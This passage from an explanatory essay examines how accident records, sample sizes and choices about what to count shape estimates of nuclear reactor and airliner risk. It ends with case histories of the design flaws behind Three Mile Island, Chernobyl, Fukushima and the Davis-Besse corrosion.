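If we could rerun those fifty years many times, the average over all the records would be correct. A few records would include an enormous disaster and overstate the risk by enough to offset the many that understate it. But an industry has only one history, which is more likely to understate the risk. Hydropower's record looked much better before the Banqiao dam failed in 1975.

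Wheatley and colleagues also describe reactor accidents as heavy-tailed. For a rough estimate, they assume one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and an average cost to society of about 100 billion dollars per accident, or 10 million dollars per reactor-year. That last figure is an average over about 9,999 reactor-years with no accident costs and one that costs 100 billion dollars.

### Concorde

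On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed, killing 113 people. The supersonic airliner had been in service for 24 years without an accident. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower*, Concorde went from being statistically the safest plane in the skies to one of the least safe. The standard measure is hull losses (aircraft missing or beyond economic repair) per million departures. Concorde's rate was zero before the crash and 12.05 in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001), the worst of any type then flying.

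Concorde had flown too little to justify either ranking. The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000) reports that the whole fleet had made fewer than 80,000 flights in its history, while the world's Boeing 737s made more than that every ten days. Ten days without a crash would be little evidence that the 737 was safe. By the rule of three, 80,000 flights without a hull loss could exclude only rates above about 37 losses per million flights. The average for jets in Boeing's summary was about 1.75, and an aircraft with that rate would have had an 87% chance of matching Concorde's perfect record.

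The crash didn't show that Concorde was the most dangerous airliner either. One loss in about 83,000 departures is compatible with an underlying rate of 0.3 to 67 losses per million departures, and at the lower end Concorde would have been safer than the average jet. The cause of the crash was more informative than the number of crashes. Investigators concluded that debris from a burst tyre had punctured one or more fuel tanks, and tyres had already burst fairly often during Concorde's fast take-offs. British regulators grounded the aircraft because a burst tyre alone should never destroy an airliner.

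Other aircraft have since lost perfect records. A newspaper article by Don Phillips, which the forum user SeoulMan (2000) reposted in *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, names five other types with no hull losses at the time: the Airbus A330 and A340 and the Boeing 777, 717 and "next-generation" 737. By the end of 2025, only the 717 still had none, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The next-generation 737 had 23, the A330 six, the 777 four and the A340 two. These aircraft had flown relatively little by 2000, and some have flown an enormous amount since, so the losses don't mean that they had become more dangerous.

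A bad early record can improve in the same way. In 2000 the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 had five hull losses and a rate of 6.54 per million departures, slightly worse than the much older Boeing 707. Phillips warned that the MD-11 had not yet made a million departures. It now has eleven hull losses, but its rate has fallen to about 3.4.

When there are so few accidents, one decision about what to count can determine the result. Boeing's 2026 table still shows no hull losses for the 787, although an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025. Boeing left that crash out because the international group that classifies accidents had listed its category as unknown or undetermined.

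### What a small sample can rule out

A small sample can still rule out high accident rates. If Indian reactors had a major accident every 50 reactor-years on average, the chance of 394 reactor-years without one would be about 1 in 2,600, so the record is good evidence against a rate that high. Whether this is useful depends on how much harm a failure does. A limit of one failure per 130 years of operation might satisfy the buyer of a machine whose failures only require repairs, but it is far too loose for a reactor.

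An analyst can also enlarge the sample by pooling data from many plants or countries. Together, the five countries in the table above had 1,827 reactor-years without a major accident, which lowers the bound to about one accident per 600 reactor-years. But this pool is biased because it includes only countries without a major accident. If every country had the same underlying rate, some would still have no accidents by luck, and pooling only those countries would make the rate look too low. The analyst has to choose the group by some other criterion, such as reactor type, and count every accident in it.

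Pooling also assumes that the plants are roughly interchangeable, although real plants differ and change over time. Wheatley and colleagues reply that most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a limited number of vendors and design classes, and face similar main dangers, such as loss of coolant, loss of outside power and extreme natural events. This is a reasonable defence of a rough worldwide estimate, which is all they want, but it wouldn't justify applying the worldwide rate to one particular plant or to a reactor that uses a different coolant.

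Raju offers a compromise for a country that seems safer or more dangerous than the rest. If French reactors are half as likely to have an accident as reactors elsewhere, a reactor-year abroad carries as much risk as two in France. The 13,373 reactor-years other countries had accumulated by the end of 2012 then count as 26,746. Adding France's own 1,874 gives 28,620, and the analyst divides all the accidents, French and foreign, by that total. The factor of two is only an illustration, and Raju suggests estimating the real factor by comparing records of less severe incidents, which are common enough to count. That works only if minor incidents and severe accidents vary together from country to country. They may not, since a country with strict reporting rules will record more incidents, and a plant that handles routine faults well can still have a sea wall that is too low.

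The Poisson formula also treats each reactor-year as a separate trial, which fails when one event can damage several reactors at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. Suppose ten reactors stand on the same stretch of coast for forty years, and a flood large enough to wreck all of them occurs on average once every 300 years. If their 400 reactor-years were separate trials, the chance of a clean record would be 26%, and forty years without an accident would be mildly reassuring. But the reactors share the same forty years of weather, so the chance is about 88%, and a clean record is very weak evidence of how often such floods occur.

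## Accident counts across the world's reactors

At Fukushima, one tsunami wrecked three reactors. Anyone who estimates nuclear risk from the history of the whole world fleet has to decide whether to count that as one accident or three, and several other choices also change the estimate. These estimates matter because they differ so much from engineers' calculations. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) compare the two for 400 reactors. The rate they take from past events, one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years, would mean one every 25 years, while the calculated rate of one per million would mean one every 2,500 years.

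### How many cores have melted?

Researchers have no official list of reactor accidents to count from. The IAEA rates nuclear events from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), and member states must report anything at level 2 or above. But Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, found that these reports stay public for only twelve months. They had to use one list from *The Guardian* and another from Benjamin Sovacool, whose work also supplied the wind and solar death rates discussed above. In an earlier article, *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), they argue that public support for nuclear power can't be fully informed while this information is unavailable.

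Raju counts only accidents at commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. There were two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima (2011). That makes eight in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

Other researchers get quite different totals from much the same history. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count ten, even though they treat Fukushima as one accident. They add Chapelcross in Scotland (1967) and three early American reactors, two experimental and one a prototype breeder. Rose and Sweeting count only four: Chapelcross, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Neither of Rose and Sweeting's lists of core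 melts included Saint-Laurent or Greifswald.

*Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (Shrader-Frechette, 2011) gives the widest count, 26, which includes accidents on eight Soviet submarines and a nuclear-powered ship. The paper divides the 26 by the world's 442 power reactors to get a 6% chance of a core melt per reactor. But the 442 exclude submarines, ships and all power reactors that had already closed, so the 6% is not a valid rate for any group of reactors. The paper more convincingly criticizes the industry for speaking at the time of three "major" accidents without explaining what made an accident major.

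Whether Fukushima counts once or three times depends on what is being estimated. Raju counts it three times because each reactor also contributed its own years to the exposure, and this is the right way to find the average number of wrecked cores per reactor-year. But the Poisson formula applies only to independent events. Fukushima counts as one event when estimating how uncertain the rate is or how often the world will have a nuclear disaster, which reduces Raju's total to six, or one per 2,500 reactor-years.

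In a June 2011 newspaper article described by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, the French writers Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche divided four wrecked reactors (one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years. They multiplied the result by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, got 1.22, and concluded that an accident in the European Union was a certainty. But 1.22 is an expected number of accidents, not a probability. By the Poisson formula, it gives a 70% chance of at least one accident. Counting Chernobyl and Fukushima as two events instead of four lowers that chance to 46%.

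Analysts also disagree about how many large releases there have been. Raju counts five reactors, including Three Mile Island, where very little radioactive material escaped. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2013), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, exclude Three Mile Island for that reason, which leaves four reactors, or two events.

The table compares each accident count with the same number of reactor-years at each of two dates, the end of 2012 and January 2026, when the IAEA's total was 20,551. No power reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima.

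| Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years per accident, to 2012 | Reactor-years per accident, to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts, including early experimental reactors; Fukushima once | 10 | 1,520 | 2,060 |
| Core melts at commercial reactors; Fukushima three times | 8 | 1,910 | 2,570 |
| Core melts at commercial reactors; Fukushima once | 6 | 2,540 | 3,430 |
| Rose and Sweeting's four core melts; Fukushima once | 4 | 3,810 | 5,140 |
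| Large releases without Three Mile Island; Fukushima once | 2 | 7,620 | 10,280 |

At the rates in the last column, today's 417 reactors would have one accident every 5 to 25 years, depending on the kind of accident. SciTechDaily reports that the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry estimated one core meltdown every 10 to 20 years, which is within this range. Chance adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting counted four accidents up to the end of 2011, and their 95% interval for the rate runs from one per 1,442 reactor-years to one per 13,548.

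### Has the rate fallen?

The dates of the six events suggest that a reactor-year in 1969 isn't equivalent to one in 2025, although all these averages treat them as if they were. By Raju's estimate, the industry had accumulated only about 5,000 reactor-years when the Greifswald accident happened in 1989, and five of the six events had occurred by then. Only Fukushima has occurred in the roughly 15,500 reactor-years since.

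The lack of accidents since Fukushima is weaker evidence of improved safety than it may seem. The fleet ran for about 5,300 reactor-years between the end of 2012 and January 2026. If accidents had continued at the earlier average of six per 15,247 reactor-years, there would have been a 12% chance of seeing none in that time.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque show how much an estimate of the current rate depends on what the analyst assumes about change. They fitted several models to the same ten accidents:

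- With a constant rate, the figure for 2011 is one accident per 1,500 reactor-years.
- With a rate that falls steadily over time, it is one per 31,000.
- With a model that gives recent years more weight, it is one per 510. The same model gives one per 23,000 for 2010, the year before Fukushima.

In the last model, evidence loses about 19% of its weight each year. Fukushima therefore dominated the estimate for 2011, but by 2026 it would have only about 5% of its original weight. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say in their abstract that Fukushima raised the risk tenfold, but the estimates in their table imply a factor of more than 40. They defend the large jump by arguing that a new accident exposes weaknesses that other plants may share. That is a reasonable judgement about other plants, but ten accidents can't show whether it is right.

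Smaller events are common enough to show a trend, if the lists are good. Using Sovacool's list, Rose and Sweeting find that the chance of an incident or accident fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. *The Guardian*'s shorter list shows no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. Sovacool's list also has 54 events in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American reactors had more events or their events were easier to find.

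Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, measure how often accidents occurred in calendar time rather than per reactor-year. In a random sample of five years, they find a 14% frequency of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world and a 67% chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above. These figures are easy to understand, but they average over decades when the fleet was much smaller than it is now, and Ha-Duong and Journé warn that the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

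### Counting costs instead of meltdowns

Another way to get more data is to count every expensive event, whether or not fuel melted. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events from across the nuclear industry, including reactors, fuel factories and waste stores. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, adding $6 million for every death. They based their estimates of frequency and size on events that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

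The rate of these events began falling in the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. In a later paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), they enlarged the collection to 216 events and put the rate at about 0.003, or a little over one event a year worldwide.

Their cost estimates are extremely heavy-tailed. Since about 1980 the costs have roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x dollars, given that it costs at least $20 million, is

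P(cost > x) = (20 million / x)^α

Wheatley and colleagues estimate the exponent α at about 0.55, which gives an event a 12% chance of costing more than a billion dollars. Each tenfold increase in cost makes an event only 3.5 times rarer, whereas in the previous section's hypothetical industry, each tenfold increase in deaths made an accident ten times rarer. Because α is below 1, the formula has no finite average, so in practice the average cost depends on the largest physically possible accident, and nobody knows how large that is.

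Chernobyl shows how much a single old accident can change such totals. In the 2015 version, Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 events. In the published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible*, from the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reproduces a ranking that puts Fukushima second, at $166 billion. If Chernobyl cost more than that, Fukushima's share of the total can't be much above 40%.

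Wheatley and colleagues also argue that frequent small accidents have given way to rarer and much larger ones. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest. They call Chernobyl and Fukushima "dragon kings", meaning accidents so large that they seem to belong to a separate class, perhaps because damage causes further damage once it passes some point. The evidence for a separate class was weak in the 2015 version, where the test on costs gave a result that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. Better reporting of small events could also explain part of the fall in the median. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, using a smaller set of 99 events, found no significant change in the distribution of costs after either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

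The forecasts are the most widely quoted part of this work. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty". In the published versions, they changed this to a 50% chance every 60 to 150 years, for a fleet of 388 reactors, without accounting for improvements made since Fukushima. They estimated the same chance of an event on the scale of Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years.

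The range of 60 to 150 years understates the real uncertainty. At one costly event a year, the formula above gives a 50% chance of another Fukushima within 63 years if the exponent α is 0.5, and within 156 years if it is 0.6, so varying α between those values accounts for the whole range. But Sornette, Maillart and Kröger estimated α at 0.7 from the smaller set of events, which would extend the period to about 380 years. The University of Sussex's press release said disasters on this scale were more likely than not to happen once or twice per century. For Fukushima, the published range implies a 37% to 69% chance of at least one in a century.

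Newer work uses precursors, events that could have become disasters, instead of costs. Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues (2021), in *The ETH Zurich curated nuclear events database*, describe 1,250 events worldwide, chosen for what they reveal about safety. They find that design-related failures are prominent when safety systems prove unreliable. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, combine precursor data with generic plant models and attribute 95% of the risk to what they call exogenous factors. They calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years of operation by the world fleet. That figure relies on modelling as well as counting, because the chance that a precursor would have become a disaster has to come from the plant models.

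### Do past accidents refute the makers' figures?

Raju goes further than any of these forecasts, claiming that the accident record almost certainly refutes the core damage rates that manufacturers give for new reactors. The French company Areva calculated 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ core damage accidents per reactor-year for its EPR (European Pressurised Reactor), or one per 1.4 million reactor-years. Westinghouse's figure for the AP1000 is 5.09 × 10⁻⁷, or one per 2 million.

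In Raju's simplest model, every reactor has always had the same accident rate λ, and every value of λ is equally likely beforehand. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that λ is no higher than some very small value λ₀ is approximately

P ≈ (λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n+1)!

At Areva's rate for the EPR, the expected number of accidents across the whole fleet by the end of 2012, λ₀T, is about 0.011. P is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ with eight accidents and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ with six.

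However, this shows only that the average reactor since the start of the industry was less safe than Areva says the EPR is, and Areva never claimed otherwise. Using Raju's count of eight accidents, the fleet's average rate was about 740 times Areva's figure and 1,030 times Westinghouse's. The companies claim that their new designs are better than the average by factors of about that size.

Raju anticipates this objection with a second model, in which the rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience:

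λ(t) = λᵢ × e^(−γt)

Here t is the number of reactor-years the world has accumulated, λᵢ is the initial rate and γ sets how quickly the rate falls. In this model, the probability that the current rate is as low as Areva's figure is still only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ with eight accidents, or 10⁻¹¹ with six. But Raju limits γ by assuming that the rate has fallen by at most a factor of 50 since the early commercial reactors, and acknowledges that changing this assumption changes the probabilities.

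That limit ruled out Areva's figure from the start, because it excludes the kind of history that could have produced both several early accidents and a very low current rate. A rate that ended at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ after a 50-fold improvement must have started at only 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a fleet with that history would be expected to have had about 0.14 core damage accidents by the end of 2012.

Fitting the same formula to Raju's six events with and without the limit shows how much the limit contributes. Both fits use corrected dates for two accidents and extend the exposure to January 2026. With the limit, the accident dates are nearly four million times less probable if the current rate equals Areva's figure than if it equals the best-fitting rate, but without the limit they are only about four times less probable. Almost all of the certainty therefore comes from the limit. The best fit without it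 is an improvement of about 60-fold, which the limit would have excluded.

None of this supports Areva's figure. Six events are too few to determine a rate that changes over time, and a current rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years fits about half as well as the best one. The record is therefore compatible with current rates more than a hundred times apart. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately would make Areva's figure fit less than a thousandth as well as the best rate, but those three accidents weren't independent, because one tsunami caused them all.

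Even the second model describes the average reactor at each moment, not a particular new design. The clearest test of a new design is its own record, as in an example Raju mentions from aviation. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so very little experience was enough to discredit it. A new reactor's record could discredit its maker's estimate as quickly only if that estimate were wrong by an enormous factor.

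Raju also argues that reactor makers don't seem to believe their own numbers. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. Officials had put the core damage frequency of the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam at 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, so fair insurance against the whole amount would cost only 2,500 rupees per reactor per year. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability. This suggests that they saw more risk than the calculation implied, but some of that risk was legal. As Raju notes, a future government could ignore the cap and demand far more, and a company might refuse a tiny chance of bankruptcy at almost any price.

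### The forecast of 1975

A fairer test uses a forecast for reactors that have since built up a long record. The Rasmussen report estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years from the failure chances of components. At that rate, 0.76 accidents would be expected in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012. Raju counts eight. If the eight were independent, the chance of at least that many would be about 1 in 700,000. Counting Fukushima as one event leaves six, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000.

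The forecast, however, covered only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the chain reaction. Both reactors at Saint-Laurent were gas-cooled with graphite in the core, and Chernobyl's design also used graphite. Without Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl, the count is five reactors (Three Mile Island, Greifswald and three at Fukushima), or three events.

The exposure should shrink too, because the 15,247 reactor-years include every other reactor type. Using the full total makes three or more events more likely under the forecast, but the chance is still about 4%. If light-water reactors ran for four-fifths of the total, it is between 2% and 3%. The result also depends on counting Greifswald, a partial melt that Rose and Sweeting don't count and that Shrader-Frechette dates to 1975. Without it there are two events, and the chance of at least two is 18%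 with the full exposure.

| Test of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, Fukushima three times | 0.76 | 8 | 0.00014% |
| All types, Fukushima once | 0.76 | 6 | 0.014% |
| Light-water only, Fukushima once | at most 0.76 | 3 | at most 4% |
| Light-water only, Fukushima once, no Greifswald | at most 0.76 | 2 | at most 18% |
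| United States only, to 2011 | 0.19 | 1 | 17% |

The last row uses Rose and Sweeting's total of 3,731 American reactor-years and counts only Three Mile Island. This row most closely matches the subject of the 1975 report, but one accident is too few to support a firm conclusion.

The forecast was probably too optimistic for light-water reactors worldwide, perhaps by a factor of four or a little more, if Greifswald counts. That error is serious, but much smaller than the factor of several hundred between the fleet's average and the makers' figures for new designs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also note that the 1975 report suggested an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or one per 3,300 reactor-years. Three events in 15,247 reactor-years is one per 5,100, within that bound.

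Sornette, Maillart and Kröger make a similar comparison with more recent calculations. Using the high end of the calculated range for light-water reactors, they expect about one core damage accident in the fleet's history but count three to five. For large releases, they expect 0.1 but count two to four. They call the discrepancies worrisome but warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions. The comparison again depends heavily on Chernobyl. Without it, Fukushima is the only large release, and the chance of at least one is about 10% when 0.1 are expected.

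### What a count includes

The best argument for counting accidents is that the count includes those with causes no designer imagined. Raju illustrates this with Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. An analyst who had never thought of a flood would have had no reason to doubt the 1 in 100 billion estimate, but the accident count includes Fukushima regardless.

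Accident counts also include the effects of human failings that are hard to calculate. According to Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, the standard calculations assume a good safety culture. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque write that evidence of waves above ten metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the Fukushima Daiichi plant was built, and that the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator ignored it. Failure rates for pumps or generators would not have accounted for this neglect.

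But a count only includes the unforeseen causes that have already produced an accident, so it can still be too low.

Industry specialists often object to fleet-wide counts because reactors aren't interchangeable, and the light-water test above shows how much the mix of reactors can affect a result. Some go further and argue that every reactor is unique, so no fleet-wide rate applies to any of them. They add that the industry learns from each accident, so plants have changed by the time the next one happens. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms and new emergency instructions.

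Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem with every client who learns from a loss, and still find stable patterns. This argument works well for the hundred or so expensive events in their data, but less well for Chernobyl and Fukushima, because two disasters are too few to show whether a pattern has been stable.

According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in accident calculation also say that critics compare different things, because many published calculations cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. Those calculations leave out floods and earthquakes, so a count of all accidents should be higher than they predict. This argument defends the method, but it doesn't justify presenting a partial result as a reactor's total risk. It also doesn't apply to the EPR and AP1000 figures, which Raju reports as including external hazards.

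The industry's other main objection is to how accidents are defined. Counting core melts gives Chernobyl the same weight as a very different accident at Saint-Laurent in 1969, a partial melt of a few dozen kilograms of fuel that stayed inside the plant. Counting only large releases is reasonable for measuring harm to the public. But the calculated figures at issue are mostly core damage frequencies, so the accident count compared with them has to include contained melts.

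Narrowing a count is risky because people tend to do it after an accident, when they can see which exclusions would help. In January 2011, the World Nuclear Association said that even a core melt with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster "from any Western reactor design". Raju recounts that the association defended this claim for a few days after the accident at Fukushima, whose reactors had an American design, and then conceded that it did not apply to all Western designs.

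## Design flaws that existed before the accident

When the World Nuclear Association made that claim in January 2011, the flaw that would wreck three reactors at Fukushima two months later was about forty years old. No accident count could have revealed it. Investigators can find such flaws after an accident, though usually too late for the plant concerned, by reading design documents, testing parts and questioning staff. They can learn from even one accident what was wrong with a plant, for how long, and who knew.

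### Three Mile Island, 1979

The cooling water in the Three Mile Island reactors was so hot that only high pressure kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, maintained the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. On 28 March 1979, the relief valve on Unit 2 opened as intended but didn't close again, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

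The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had misled the operators. A light on the panel showed that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The water level in the pressurizer was also rising, although the reactor was losing water. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling it, so when the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

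Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators closed a second valve, which stopped the leak before anything was damaged.

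Several people saw the danger. According to Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Joe Kelly suggested in November 1977 that the company warn its customers. A colleague answered that the operators at Davis-Besse had done the right thing, since the event had ended well. Bert Dunn, who led the company's emergency cooling work, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. The President's Commission quotes an internal company warning that if the same event happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would be uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, had also spotted the problem, but neither the company nor the NRC told the plants' operators what to do.

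The accident's trigger, a relief valve sticking open, had already occurred nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The Commission also noted that, on the Rasmussen report's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. It presumably meant the leak and not the damage to the core, since the report's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years gave only a 2% chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years.

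Unit 2 had been in commercial service for three months, so the clean record that reassured people came from other plants. Some of those plants had the same valve, the same misleading light and operators with the same training. After years without a reactor accident that harmed the American public, regulators and companies had come to treat the plants' safety as settled.

After the accident, the NRC required plants to show operators directly whether a relief valve was open. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which raised standards for training and staffing. Blandford and May report that INPO keeps its ratings of operators confidential so that criticism can be frank.

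### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactor, an RBMK, had two flaws that made each other worse. In this design, graphite sustains the chain reaction and water carries away the heat, but the water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so boiling speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. At normal power, other effects outweighed this feedback, but at low power the feedback could outweigh them.

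Physicists measure such effects in units called β. If a disturbance adds more than 1β, the power can multiply many times before the control rods have moved far. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), Soviet engineers began measuring the effect of steam at the first large RBMK, at Leningrad, in 1973. With fresh fuel and 211 extra neutron absorbers in the core, steam slowed the reaction slightly. With older fuel and 32 absorbers, it could add about 5β. The designers had chosen a core with this property because it let plants burn their fuel for longer, which saved money. In their safety analysis, they assumed that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down, but calculations in 1980 and 1985 showed that the power would rise out of control.

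The other flaw was in the control rods. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was withdrawn. When a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, graphite replaced that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber arrived. The emergency shutdown could therefore briefly increase the power, and full insertion took 18 seconds. A draft design from 1965 had absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core, but most absorbers in the final version were only 5 metres long.

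The warnings began more than ten years before the Chernobyl accident, when an accident at Leningrad on 30 November 1975 destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a ministry commission recommended more work on the emergency shutdown system, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted a faster one. Nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real cause. Nuclear Engineering International reports that new rules after the Leningrad accident required operators to shut down if the core had less than the equivalent of 15 fully inserted control rods. Staff at Chernobyl thought the limit helped them keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that with fewer rods in the core, steam would speed up the reaction more.

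In late 1983, engineers saw the control-rod effect in start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer proposed that no more than 150 of the 211 rods be fully withdrawn and told other plants to expect restrictions, but these were never introduced.

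The trigger was a test on 26 April 1986 of whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The operators ran the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, well below the planned 700, with almost all the control rods withdrawn. The IAEA judges that the emergency shutdown at the end of the test was probably decisive, but isn't certain what started the surge. It notes that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have led to almost the same accident. The exact trigger hardly matters for judging the other RBMKs, because they all had the same design flaws.

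This reversed the first official explanation. In August 1986, Soviet experts had blamed an improbable combination of violations by the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found that plausible. By 1992 the advisers had learned that some of the supposed violations, including running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. They still criticized the operators for changing the test plan on the spot. Under the first explanation, the safe years at other RBMKs were fairly good evidence that those plants were sound, but the revised explanation implies they showed mainly that nobody had yet operated an RBMK in conditions where its design flaws could cause an accident.

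Soviet officials told the IAEA's advisers that, after the accident, engineers installed up to 90 extra absorbers in each core, used more highly enriched fuel and fitted redesigned control rods. The engineers also cut the time for full rod insertion to 12 seconds and added 24 fast safety rods that take effect in under 2.5 seconds. The authorities announced the main measures within six weeks of the accident. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted, took this speed as evidence that the designers had already understood the problem.

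### Fukushima and the flood at Blayais

The flaw at Fukushima was that most of the backup generators, switchboards and batteries stood low in buildings close to the sea, where one flood could disable them all. The first reactor started up in 1971. A method introduced in 2002 led the plant's owner, TEPCO, to design for a tsunami of 5.4 to 6.1 metres.

France had an early warning of this kind of failure. EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* describes how waves from the Gironde estuary washed over the dikes of the Blayais plant on the night of 27 December 1999 and flooded the basements of two buildings. Two of the four reactors shut down. French rules had required designers of estuary plants to plan for combinations such as a thousand-year river flood or a thousand-year storm surge on top of a very high tide. As listed by ASN, the French nuclear regulator, these combinations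 set a water level but leave out wind-driven waves on top of it.

The plant's owner, EDF, then recalculated the flood level at every French site and added other causes of flooding, such as damage to a water storage structure. The flaw at Blayais had existed since the plant was built, and the flood exposed it without destroying a reactor. A similar weakness remained at Fukushima for another eleven years.

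TEPCO also had warnings about its own coast. In 2002, a Japanese government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the offshore trench, including the part facing Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used that opinion to calculate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site. The company decided the question needed more study. The IAEA's report on the accident, quoted by International Business Times, found that TEPCO took no interim precautions and that the Japanese regulator didn't require any.

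On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. The one that kept running was air-cooled and stood on slightly higher ground. It powered Units 5 and 6, whose cores escaped damage, so better-placed equipment would probably have helped the other units too.

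Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and then required plants to reassess their tsunami defences and protect their backup power. According to International House of Japan (2026), INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, thought TEPCO might have coped better with the tsunami if its staff had been more willing to challenge assumptions.

### A flaw found in time

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick, designed to resist corrosion rather than pressure, still held the water in. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water.

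The acid had been corroding the steel for several years. Staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid and repeatedly changed air filters clogged with rust, but had not traced the source. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants of this kind to check for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The owner replaced the lid and restarted the reactor in 2004, and the NRC ordered more thorough inspections at similar plants.

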